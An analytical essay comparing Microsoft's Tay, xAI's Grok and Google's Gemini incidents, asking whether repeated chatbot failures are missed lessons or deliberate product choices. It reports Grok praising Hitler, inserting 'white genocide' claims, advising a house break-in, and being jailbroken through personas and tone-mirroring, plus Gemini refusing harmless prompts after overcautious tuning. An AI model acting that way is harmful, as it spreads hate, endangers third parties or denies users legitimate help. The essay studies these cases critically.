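# When AI developers repeat a rival's failure because they want a different product

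## What counts as repeating a rival's failure, and where a product's values are set

AI products often misbehave in ways the public has already seen in a competitor's product. The usual explanation is that the second company failed to learn from the first one's trouble, and a less common one is that it knew about the trouble but wanted a different product. Two chatbot cases, nine years apart, are a good test of both explanations.

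Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and in less than a day users had baited it into posting racist messages and praising Hitler, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Microsoft took it down, and *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) quotes the company's head of research apologising for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the same network (now X), posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

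Commentators quickly connected Grok's failure to Tay's. Jacobin's *Grok's Antisemitic Meltdown Was Entirely Predictable* (2025) cited Tay as the precedent. The Intercept (2025) added Microsoft's Zo in 2017, Meta's BlenderBot in 2022, and Grok itself two months earlier, when it cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, was more careful. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, she acknowledged that the technology had changed but said that hate speech is bound to appear unless somebody deliberately guards against it. A reader could easily conclude from this that xAI ignored a warning.

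That step holds only if xAI and Microsoft wanted the same thing from their bots and minded the same errors about equally. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell, a researcher in AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, doubts that they did. He attributes Tay's racism to manipulation by users and poor safeguards, and Grok's output at least partly to its design. If he is right, Tay is a poor guide to what xAI was trying to do. That still wouldn't show that xAI wanted praise of Hitler. A company can choose a design for one reason and get output that nobody there wanted, so the argument requires more precise terms than "learned" and "did not learn".

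### Five terms

A *recurrence* is harmful or unwanted behaviour by an AI product, of a kind that another developer's product has already made public. Grok's praise of Hitler, nine years after Tay's, is an example. The term means only that the later behaviour resembles the earlier one, and doesn't imply blame. Zo's remark about violence in the Quran, in answer to a question about healthcare, is not a recurrence, because Microsoft had also made Tay. Whether two cases match depends on how broadly the kind is defined. Tay and Grok match if the kind is antisemitic output, but less well if it is a bot that strangers corrupted on purpose.

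A *missed lesson* is a recurrence that happened because the developer did not take in, or did not act on, what the rival's incident showed, though it should have, given its own aims. For example, a bank that wants a courteous help bot would miss the lesson of Tay if it let the bot learn, unfiltered, from whatever anonymous visitors type.

*Chosen behaviour* is output the developer wanted, even if rivals would call it a failure. For example, Rumage writes in *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* that xAI programmed Grok to answer "spicy" questions that most chatbots avoid.

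An *accepted risk* is output the developer did not want but knowingly made more likely for the sake of something else it wanted. BlenderBot is a plausible example. Meta released it with a warning that it could make rude or offensive comments, and the bot later wrote that it was "not implausible" that Jewish people control the economy.

An *own-standard failure* is output that breaks an aim or rule the developer had already stated. OpenAI has published a rule against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so a ChatGPT answer that merely flatters the user is an own-standard failure.

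We can identify an own-standard failure by comparing the output with the developer's earlier statement, whereas calling something a missed lesson, a chosen behaviour or an accepted risk requires knowing what the developer knew and wanted. The same output can therefore be both an accepted risk and an own-standard failure. Even a chosen behaviour can break a published rule if the company writes one thing and trains for another. Because the statement must come before the output, xAI's explanation after the July posts that it intended Grok to be helpful and truthful cannot by itself serve as the standard, though its earlier announcements can.

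### Where the values enter

A developer's *product values* are what it wants the product to do and to refuse, including which errors it most wants to avoid. Developers set these values in several stages, starting with the choice of training data. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large collection of text, and the developer decides what goes into the collection and how much weight each part gets. Snoswell notes that OpenAI showed its early model GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it rated Wikipedia's quality higher. xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, and Musk has asked X users for facts that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

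Fine-tuning then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Timoneda (2026) describes the usual sequence in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The developer first trains the model on prompts paired with good replies. Without this step, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" may continue with another question, about Germany. A few thousand pairs, or even one thousand, are enough to teach it to answer questions. Next, the model writes four to nine answers to each of many prompts, and human raters rank them from best to worst. The developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings, then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Some developers now let an AI system do part of the rating.

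A company spells out what it counts as a bad answer in the manual it gives its raters. Snoswell reports that Business Insider's investigation of xAI found the company had told its raters to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In the same documents, xAI told them that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or pretend both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. In a case Rumage gives from the same investigation, Grok had answered that a diversity quota at Disney could help "meaningful representation". xAI's staff flagged the answer as a violation, though another company's manual might have allowed it.

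Fine-tuning also teaches models behavior that no manual specifies. Timoneda explains that models learn to agree with users because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A developer can therefore end up with a sycophantic product even if its manual forbids sycophancy. So the manual is good evidence of what the company wanted, but weaker evidence of why the product behaved as it did.

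The third point of entry is the system prompt, the instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Changing it requires no retraining, so one person can alter the product's behavior in minutes. According to Rumage, an xAI employee instructed Grok in February 2025 to ignore news sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added a line over the 4 July weekend that year telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

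Filters are separate from the model. Some block a request before the model receives it, and others alter or stop an answer before the user sees it. They can enforce a ban on hate speech, but they can also serve very different purposes. Snoswell gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose developer censors discussion of Tiananmen Square.

The last part of the product is the setting in which the developer releases it, meaning who can address it, what it reads and who sees its replies. Tay took in what Twitter users fed it and answered in public. Grok reads X posts as they appear, and any user can call it into a thread. An antisemitic answer that would reach one person in a private chat is published when Grok posts it on X. xAI's July 2025 account points to this part of the product, since the company blamed code that left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", as quoted in Engadget's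 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can see the setting when a company publishes its system prompt, as xAI began to do on the code-hosting site GitHub after an earlier Grok scandal in May 2025. Because the prompt was public, outsiders noticed after the July posts that xAI had deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*.

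The other steps are harder to observe. Outsiders can see only the effects of filters, and a refusal that comes from a filter can look just like one that comes from training. The public sees rating manuals through leaks, or in edited form as a published statement of principles. Training data is the hardest to inspect. Snoswell, for example, could not establish whether xAI ever used the "politically incorrect" facts that Musk had asked for. Timoneda concludes that developers disclose only part of the process, and that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. He proposes inferring a developer's policy from how its product answers different users.

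As a result, the visible part may attract more attention than it deserves. Public argument about Grok focused on the deleted line because people could read it. Messing, whom Engadget consulted, doubted that the line was the "smoking gun" and said he would work on a model's later training to prevent hateful answers, rather than rely on a simple system prompt. People reading a published prompt can see what a company asked for on a given day, but not what the training had already made likely.

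### What the developers say they want

OpenAI states its aims in the Model Spec, a public document first issued in 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", which is close to the distinction between an own-standard failure and a chosen behaviour. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override the Spec's defaults but not its hard rules. For example, the Spec has a default against abuse, so an unprompted insult would be a failure, but the model should generally insult a user who asks to be roasted.

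The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI rebuilt it around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority much the same. However, users can now override the principle of controlling side effects, such as irreversible actions, which nobody could override before. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record four earlier updates between September 2025 and August 2026, so anyone who alleges that OpenAI failed by its own standard has to check the version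 in force at the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec has limits as a standard. It describes the model rather than the whole product, so it leaves out filters and much of the setting. OpenAI also usually writes it for a point up to three months ahead, and says its models do not yet fully match it. A mismatch can therefore mean that training went wrong or only that it has not caught up.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec a constitution. CNA describes it as a written set of principles that guides the model's behaviour and makes the values behind it more transparent. In thezvi's view, the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened this difference. It is easier to show that an answer broke a rule than that it fell short of a virtue,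 so failures by a developer's own standard should be easier to prove when that standard is written like OpenAI's.

xAI's best-known statement of aims is much shorter. Before founding the company, Musk told Fox News in April 2023 that he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and he later promised a focus on truth "whether politically correct or not". While it was removing the July 2025 posts, xAI repeated that it was "training only truth-seeking". The published prompts add detail. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

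OpenAI shares xAI's stated concern for truth, listing truthfulness and objectivity among its defaults, but the two companies expect different errors. Musk worries that a model will bend the facts to fit progressive opinion, while OpenAI warns against a model that tells users what it thinks they want to hear. Both companies object to moralising. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI marks an answer that opens with ethical questions as a violation. The companies disagree about how much weight to give each error, and a phrase like "truth-seeking" doesn't specify the weights, so a critic of xAI has less to test an output against than a critic of OpenAI has.

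### The company behind Grok

xAI has changed owner once and name twice, which complicates any talk of what "the company" had said or known. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left it in 2018, launched xAI in July 2023 as a challenge to what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT. In March 2025 xAI bought X, in a deal that valued the network at $33 billion. From then on one company controlled both the chatbot and the place where it posted, whereas Microsoft had released Tay on somebody else's network.

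SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. By the end of that month, Rumage reports, six of xAI's twelve founders had left. On 6 July 2026 it took the name SpaceXAI and stopped being a separate company within SpaceX, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates that name to February, but the company's announcement, which Engadget reproduces, is dated 6 July. Musk announced the current name, SpaceX Super Intelligence or SpaceXSI, on 4 October 2026, after Trump had urged officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026). xAI is still the clearest label across all these dates, and it was the company's name when Grok produced the posts of July 2025.

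## The case that some repeats are deliberate choices

A company can know about a rival's scandal and still not want the rival's remedy. Since Grok's launch, Musk and xAI have said, roughly, that other developers had made their chatbots timid and politically slanted, and that xAI wanted to build one that was neither. If that was the aim, xAI intended some of the answers that would embarrass Google or OpenAI, and was willing to tolerate others to get the product it wanted. Most of the evidence for this view comes from xAI's many statements about what it wanted.

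### What xAI said it was building

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and told people who hate humour not to use it. Musk added that Grok "loves sarcasm", according to Tech Newsday's *Musk Launches AI chatbot Grok*. The pitch compared Grok with its competitors, and Fortune (2023) followed up by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it would not answer questions about political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories or "nonsensical content". A chatbot's account of its own rules is unreliable, but the reply does suggest what sort of customer xAI wanted.

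In the more sober parts of the announcement, xAI said it wanted its tools to be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views" and to give users more power, "subject to the law". It also said it would work on safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". So xAI wanted guardrails against grave harms but was much more relaxed about rudeness and political offence.

Musk supplied the political reasons. He has accused other AI companies of "woke" bias, a label critics apply to progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects. Rumage reports that Musk thinks such bias could be "deadly" because it keeps a model from seeking and telling the truth. Musk sees training an AI to be woke as training it to lie, and on that view a slanted answer would be a much worse fault than a rude one.

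Musk repeated this position at the launch of Grok-3 in February 2025, when he called Grok "maximally truth-seeking" even where the truth is "at odds with what is politically correct", according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk’s xAI Introduces Grok-3 AI Chatbot*. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. It claimed in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had designed Grok to answer only to evidence and reason, "without regard to political correctness". The earliest of these statements came about 20 months before Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, so xAI did not invent the aim afterwards as an excuse.

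xAI did not get such a chatbot immediately. When Grok reached paying users in December 2023, some found that it gave progressive answers to political questions. By February 2025, when Business Insider reported on xAI's internal training documents, the company had its human raters looking for such answers. Besides the instructions to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", Rumage describes guidance to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. He also reports that xAI trained Grok to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream narratives.

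These documents are better evidence of xAI's product values than its advertising, because the company did not write them for customers. Together, the instructions describe a chatbot that disputes progressive claims more readily than its rivals do. They are not evidence that xAI wanted hate speech, because nobody following them faithfully would reward praise of Hitler.

xAI's later system prompts are also informative. In its complaint xAI quotes the published prompts for Grok 4.1, a model it released in November 2025. One line says that a response should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they are well substantiated. Czopek found almost the same words in the prompt of July 2025, and xAI deleted them after the antisemitic posts. By the time of Grok 4.1 xAI had an incident of its own to learn from, and it still wanted the instruction. This is good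 evidence that xAI chose the instruction knowingly. It is much weaker evidence about any particular answer that Grok gave under it.

### Unhinged Mode

The clearest example of chosen behaviour is Grok's Unhinged Mode. xAI described it on its FAQ page before it was available, and B&T, an Australian trade magazine, reported that the company was promising responses that would be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur stand-up comic still learning the craft. If a user switches this mode on and Grok offends them, the product is working as intended, so xAI learns nothing useful from the objection that Microsoft's Tay was offensive too.

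xAI later softened the wording. In the version of the page dated 12 May 2025, the company writes that telling Grok to be "unhinged" *may* result in such a style, and that Grok would then be offensive "sometimes" (xAI, 2025). It lists the mode alongside milder choices, such as joking like a funny uncle or speaking like a wizard, and emphasises that the user directs the conversation. xAI had first presented offence as what the customer was getting and now presented it as something closer to an accepted risk, although the feature itself may not have changed.

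Unhinged Mode was one of several such features. By September 2025, Grok also had a flirtatious avatar that could strip on command and a "spicy" setting for images and video, according to Business Insider (2025), which called the design deliberately provocative. When SpaceX, which had bought xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to tell investors about these products. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the filing, in which SpaceX names Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes among the risks to its business and explains that it designed such modes to give franker and more irreverent answers.

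In that filing, SpaceX acknowledges that the design is deliberate and that it could bring trouble, so the company knowingly accepted the risk. A company has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors and no commercial reason to exaggerate them, so this admission deserves more trust than a boast on X. However, it covers only modes that a user selects, and the July 2025 posts appeared in public threads, where most readers had not selected a mode.

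### Refusals and slanted answers as failures

xAI's preference also has a serious argument behind it. A chatbot can fail by producing something hateful, false or dangerous. It can also fail by refusing a harmless question, by lecturing a person who wanted information, or by bending an answer to suit somebody's politics. Scandals mostly concern hateful or dangerous output, because an outrageous post makes a good screenshot and a needless refusal rarely does. A developer that learned only from scandals would therefore keep tightening its product and would seldom hear about the cost.

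A developer can't minimise both the hateful answers it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. Suppose a filter scores each answer for offensiveness and blocks those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more hateful answers, but also more jokes, quotations and history lessons. Raising it lets more of both through. A more accurate filter improves the trade-off, but somebody still has to decide how many harmless answers to give up for each hateful one stopped. Two companies with identical filters and identical knowledge of past incidents could reasonably pick different cut-offs.

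xAI makes much the same point in its complaint about the people who rate answers. One developer might reward "unvarnished candor on politically sensitive topics", it writes, while another might penalise anything that seems insensitive, whatever the evidence. It offers a toy example from basketball. A model that has learned from ordinary text might name Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets could retrain it on selected data until it named Shai Gilgeous-Alexander instead. Nothing in the process is a malfunction, and a Denver fan who called the new answer a bug would have misunderstood what the developer was doing.

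xAI's competitors accept a good part of this, as the tobacco example in OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates. But no technical fact settles how many offensive answers a developer should risk in order to avoid a needless refusal.

Another argument is that users should have a choice. xAI holds that everyone aged 13 and above should be free to use Grok in a way that suits them, so long as they obey the law, don't harm themselves or others, and respect the company's guardrails. If developers offer products with different values, people can choose a cautious assistant or a vulgar one. They would lose that choice if every developer adopted the strictest rival's rules after each incident. I think this is the most persuasive part of the case for features like Unhinged Mode, where users hear insults they asked for. It is much less persuasive when the output affects someone who never chose Grok, such as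 the subject of a faked photograph.

xAI does not always defer to the user either. Another line in the Grok 4.1 prompts allows the model to ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces "a certain format or partisan response". A user who demands a one-word verdict on a politician may therefore get a paragraph. Where the two aims conflict, xAI gives its own idea of truth-seeking priority over the customer's instructions.

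xAI's descriptions of Grok are also in tension. In parts of the complaint, xAI presents Grok as the chatbot without an ideology and says competitors have distorted theirs. Elsewhere, it says developers make "important value judgments at every stage" and calls its own prompts the product of editorial judgement. Only the second description supports the claim that xAI wanted a different product, because the first implies that there is one correct product and everyone else has built it badly. xAI has a legal reason to stress editorial judgement, since its argument that Colorado is interfering with its speech is stronger if Grok's answers express the company's choices. xAI's statements about truth are older and far more frequent. But a company can believe that its values are simply the truth and still have chosen them, so the tension weakens xAI's claim to neutrality more than it weakens the claim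 that xAI acted deliberately.

### Google's pause and xAI's image tool

An incident at Google in February 2024 shows how differently two developers can interpret the same failure. Users who asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for pictures of popes, Vikings, America's Founding Fathers or German soldiers of the 1940s got images of people of various ethnicities. The images often played down White people or left them out, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. On 22 February, three weeks after adding image generation to Gemini, Google stopped the chatbot from making images of people.

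The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Because Google has users all over the world, it also wanted a request for football players or somebody walking a dog to return a range of people. According to Raghavan, the tuning for range failed to account for requests that plainly should not show a range, and over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts altogether.

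Gemini's trouble therefore came partly from an effort to avoid other people's failures. This helps xAI's argument, because a developer that acts on every earlier scandal can cause a new one by overcorrecting. But Google concluded that it should keep its goal and handle the exceptions properly. Raghavan defended showing a range of people when the request is general, and promised to improve the feature and test it extensively before turning it back on.

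Musk drew another conclusion on the day of the pause. He posted that "perhaps it is now clear" why Grok is so important, and that pursuing the truth "without regard to criticism" had never been more essential (Benzinga, 2024). He treated Gemini's images as the natural result of a developer worrying too much about giving offence. If he is right, the developer should worry less about offence instead of tuning the model more carefully.

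Six months later xAI gave Grok an image tool. It lacked most of the guardrails that had become standard in the industry and produced pictures that ChatGPT blocked, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. Much of the fun came from depicting real people, which Raghavan had listed among the traps. Fortune (2024) described users making images of Kamala Harris as a dominatrix and Donald Trump as Rambo, and judged the hands-off approach central to the product's appeal. Other users made images of Musk taking part in a school shooting. One admirer praised Grok-2 as the most "uncensored model of its class yet", and Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!"

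The evidence doesn't show that the Gemini incident caused xAI to build the tool this way. Musk had held these views since at least 2023, and his post also advertised a new version of Grok due in two weeks. The incident probably didn't change what either company fundamentally wanted. But both knew the same public facts, so their different responses owe more to their values than to their information.

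xAI returned to the episode in its 2026 lawsuit, and there it overreached. xAI cites Gemini's pictures to illustrate how developers' editorial choices lead to different outputs, and says it knows of no report that Grok has produced anything similar. But Google chose the general policy of showing a range of people. On Raghavan's account it did not choose, and did not want, ethnically diverse German soldiers from the 1940s. The same distinction protects xAI from critics who infer from its taste for political incorrectness that it wanted praise of Hitler.

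Another example in the complaint has the same weakness. A blogger told four chatbots that he needed gas for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered "Walk", while Grok answered "Drive" and explained that the car has to be at the pump. The other three gave saving fuel as one of their reasons, so xAI suggests that they have "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that they overlooked the car. If we look for values behind outputs, we can find them nearly anywhere, including behind plain mistakes.

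### A small decision model

The claim that two developers can learn the same thing and then act differently is easier to assess with some arithmetic. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to keep a permissive setting, such as an image tool that will draw real politicians. Let B be the benefit to the developer of keeping that setting for a year instead of using a stricter one. It may consist of extra users, extra revenue, or just a product closer to what the company wants. Let p be the chance that the setting causes a public incident during the year, and let C be the cost of an incident to the developer. The developer keeps the setting when

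B > p × C.

Now a rival with a similar setting has an incident, and everyone who pays attention raises their estimate of p from 1% to 5%. The table shows three developers, each with B = 2. All the numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company.

| Developer | C | Expected cost before (p = 1%) | Estimate of p after the rival's incident | Expected cost it acts on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
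| High cost, learns | 100 | 1 | 5% | 5 | Stops |
| Low cost, learns | 20 | 0.2 | 5% | 1 | Continues |
| High cost, does not learn | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 | Continues |

The two developers that learned made the same correction, raising p from 1% to 5%. For the one with C = 100, the expected cost rises from 1 to 5, which is more than the benefit of 2, so it stops. For the one with C = 20, the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 1, which is still less than the benefit, so it continues. A developer stops when p exceeds B/C, which is 2% for the high-cost developer and 10% for the low-cost one.

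The third developer missed the lesson because it paid no attention. It continues because it believes that its expected cost is still 1 when it is really 5, and by its own aims it should have stopped. If it and the low-cost developer both have an incident the following year, the public will see two companies repeating a rival's failure and won't be able to tell from the outputs alone which one missed the lesson. An incident also wouldn't show that the low-cost developer had miscalculated. At a steady 5% a year, with each year independent of the others, it has about a 40% chance of at least one incident within ten years, even if continuing is the right choice every year given its own aims.

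Actual companies plausibly differ in both B and C. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* connects the sexualised images that Grok generated with a drive for more users, which suggests a large B. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes part of C. It warns that harmful or illegal output from Grok could lead to claims, investigations, legal liability and damage to the brand. It also says that the company could "continue to be" subject to claims and investigations, so some had already begun. Google probably had more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot in 2024 than xAI did. Raghavan took care to explain that Gemini was separate from Google Search, and he recommended Search for reliable information about current events.

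A rival's incident can also change B. Suppose Gemini's trouble convinces a developer that a strict setting is more likely to cause slanted images and needless refusals than it had thought, and that avoiding this risk is worth another 4. Its B rises from 2 to 6. Now even the developer with C = 100 keeps its permissive setting at p = 5%, because B is greater than pC, which is 5. This example puts numbers on Musk's reading of the Gemini affair, in which one company's scandal can make another less cautious even when everyone is well informed.

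The model shows that a recurrence does not prove ignorance, but it does not show that any actual recurrence was a choice. Any setting can be justified with a large enough B or a small enough C, so picking those values after the event explains nothing. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, since C includes only the developer's own losses. Even where the model fits, it describes a developer accepting a risk rather than choosing a behaviour.

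A developer also usually has more than two options. Suppose the low-cost developer could add a narrow filter, such as one that stops a chatbot from praising Hitler but lets it stay rude, sarcastic and politically incorrect. If the filter brings p back down from 5% to 1%, the developer's expected cost falls from 1 to 0.2, a gain of 0.8, in exchange for 0.2 in lost benefit. A developer that had understood the rival's incident would install the filter, however little it minded bad publicity. So "we wanted a different product" is a much weaker explanation when the developer had a specific safeguard available that would have sacrificed little benefit and did not use it.

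A permissive product makes some of these filters harder to build. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company which doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" faces a more complex problem with more grey areas. If a product allows no sexual images, its filter only has to recognise them, but if it allows some, the filter also has to separate lawful images from unlawful ones and will make mistakes that the stricter product avoids. Choosing the permissive setting therefore raises p and makes it harder to lower again.

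Two of the people who spoke to The Washington Post said that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. If this is true, xAI's managers had the information they needed to weigh the risk. They may have judged it worth taking, or they may have missed the lesson because they never seriously considered the warnings.

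## The case that the company failed by its own standard

On four occasions in 2025, xAI said publicly that Grok had done something the company did not want. If xAI had only wanted a different product, it could have defended what Grok wrote and suggested that critics use ChatGPT. Critics can therefore judge Grok by xAI's own standard rather than by Microsoft's or Google's.

### February: the instruction to ignore Musk's critics

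Within a week of Grok 3's release in February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and asked to see its "thought process". They discovered that its system prompt told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin said the employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin called the employee's change "obviously not in line with our values", as Czopek reports.

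It's hard to disagree with him. The prompt excluded evidence because of whom it criticised, which is worse than a rude answer by xAI's own ranking of errors. Babuschkin added that "the system is working as it should", since xAI let users inspect its prompts. That openness did help users catch the line, but one employee had still been able to change Grok's answers for everybody without a second person checking.

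A few days earlier, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. So xAI treated some shocking answers as faults even while it was offering Unhinged Mode.

### May: "white genocide"

In mid-May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the organised killing of white farmers, in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got a paragraph on farm attacks that didn't mention baseball. Grok also raised the subject with other users in response to a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

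xAI said on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change had violated its "internal policies and core values". As a remedy, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded that chatbots "ultimately" express what their creators tell them to, whatever values their training data contains. This describes the mechanism fairly, since Grok was following an instruction. But "creators" could mean the company or just the person who wrote the instruction. Musk was himself making unfounded claims about white genocide that month, so a critic may reasonably suspect that whoever made the change was trying to please him. Even so, it's difficult to think of anyone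 who would have wanted the result. A propagandist would want the claim in conversations about South Africa, and would gain nothing from inserting it into replies about baseball.

### July: the posts and xAI's explanation

On 8 July a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called the children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg keep turning up in "extreme leftist activism", and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Another user asked why Hitler would be effective, and Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and using camps.

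Besides its political output that day, Grok advised a user on how to break into a particular man's house, listing the tools to bring and estimating from the man's posts when he would be asleep, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

xAI gave its full explanation on 12 July, in a statement that the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some code "upstream" of the bot, separate from the language model itself. The change accidentally added eleven old instructions to what Grok read before answering. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and turned the bot off at about 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update.

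The company then searched for the cause with ablation tests. In an ablation test, engineers remove part of the prompt, run similar posts through the system again and see whether the bad replies stop. xAI blamed three of the eleven instructions:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
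- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values". The company said they also made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. xAI deleted all eleven instructions, rewrote the surrounding system and simulated the threads that had triggered the problem to test the fix. It also added monitoring and new checks before release.

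### Which instructions were to blame?

Most early coverage blamed Grok's Hitler posts on the line about "politically incorrect" claims in xAI's published prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Musk complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and xAI had added the line by 6 July. A programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) dated the change to 7 July. Michigan Public connected the posts with this line, as did Willison, an independent AI researcher, on 10 July. Willison added a correction on 12 July because the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. Even after xAI's apology, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* treated the published line and the lines xAI blamed as the same instructions.

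The published line concerns claims and requires Grok to be able to substantiate them. The blamed line describes Grok as willing to offend a particular group of people, and it has no such requirement. A model that faithfully followed the published line would need evidence before it generalised about people called Steinberg, whereas one that followed the blamed line would not.

However, xAI's tests don't necessarily show that the published "politically incorrect" line was harmless. If either of two instructions is enough to produce a bad reply, the reply will persist when only one is removed, so testing them one at a time would make both look harmless. The published line could also have contributed without being enough by itself. To rule out these possibilities, xAI would have had to test the lines in combination. It may have done so, since it said that it ran "multiple ablations", but its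 statement gives no results for the published line.

Independent research supports another part of xAI's diagnosis. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok on X, dating from March to early October 2025. They found that Grok was generally robust against direct abuse, but that users got past its safeguards fairly easily by giving it a persona or getting it to mirror their tone. An instruction to match the tone of a post could therefore plausibly do serious damage in a thread full of extremists. The findings also suggest that the problem was larger than xAI admitted. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, while *@GrokSet* describes a general weakness in seven months of data. Deleting the old instructions therefore probably removed an aggravating factor but left the weakness in place.

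In a related objection that Willison quotes with approval, Ian Bicking doubted that a changed system prompt could be the whole explanation, because a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, the instructions triggered Grok's behavior, but its training had made that behavior easy to trigger. In that case, xAI accurately described the trigger as independent of the language model, but its emphasis on that point was misleading because the model's training was also a cause.

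### What xAI wanted, what it risked and what it disowned

The July episode combines several things that xAI's critics and defenders both tend to treat as one. xAI wanted Grok to be blunt. It also wanted Grok to contradict progressive opinion and the press when Grok had evidence, and it wrote this into its published prompt. If Grok had annoyed a progressive reader with a well-supported claim, it would have been behaving as xAI intended.

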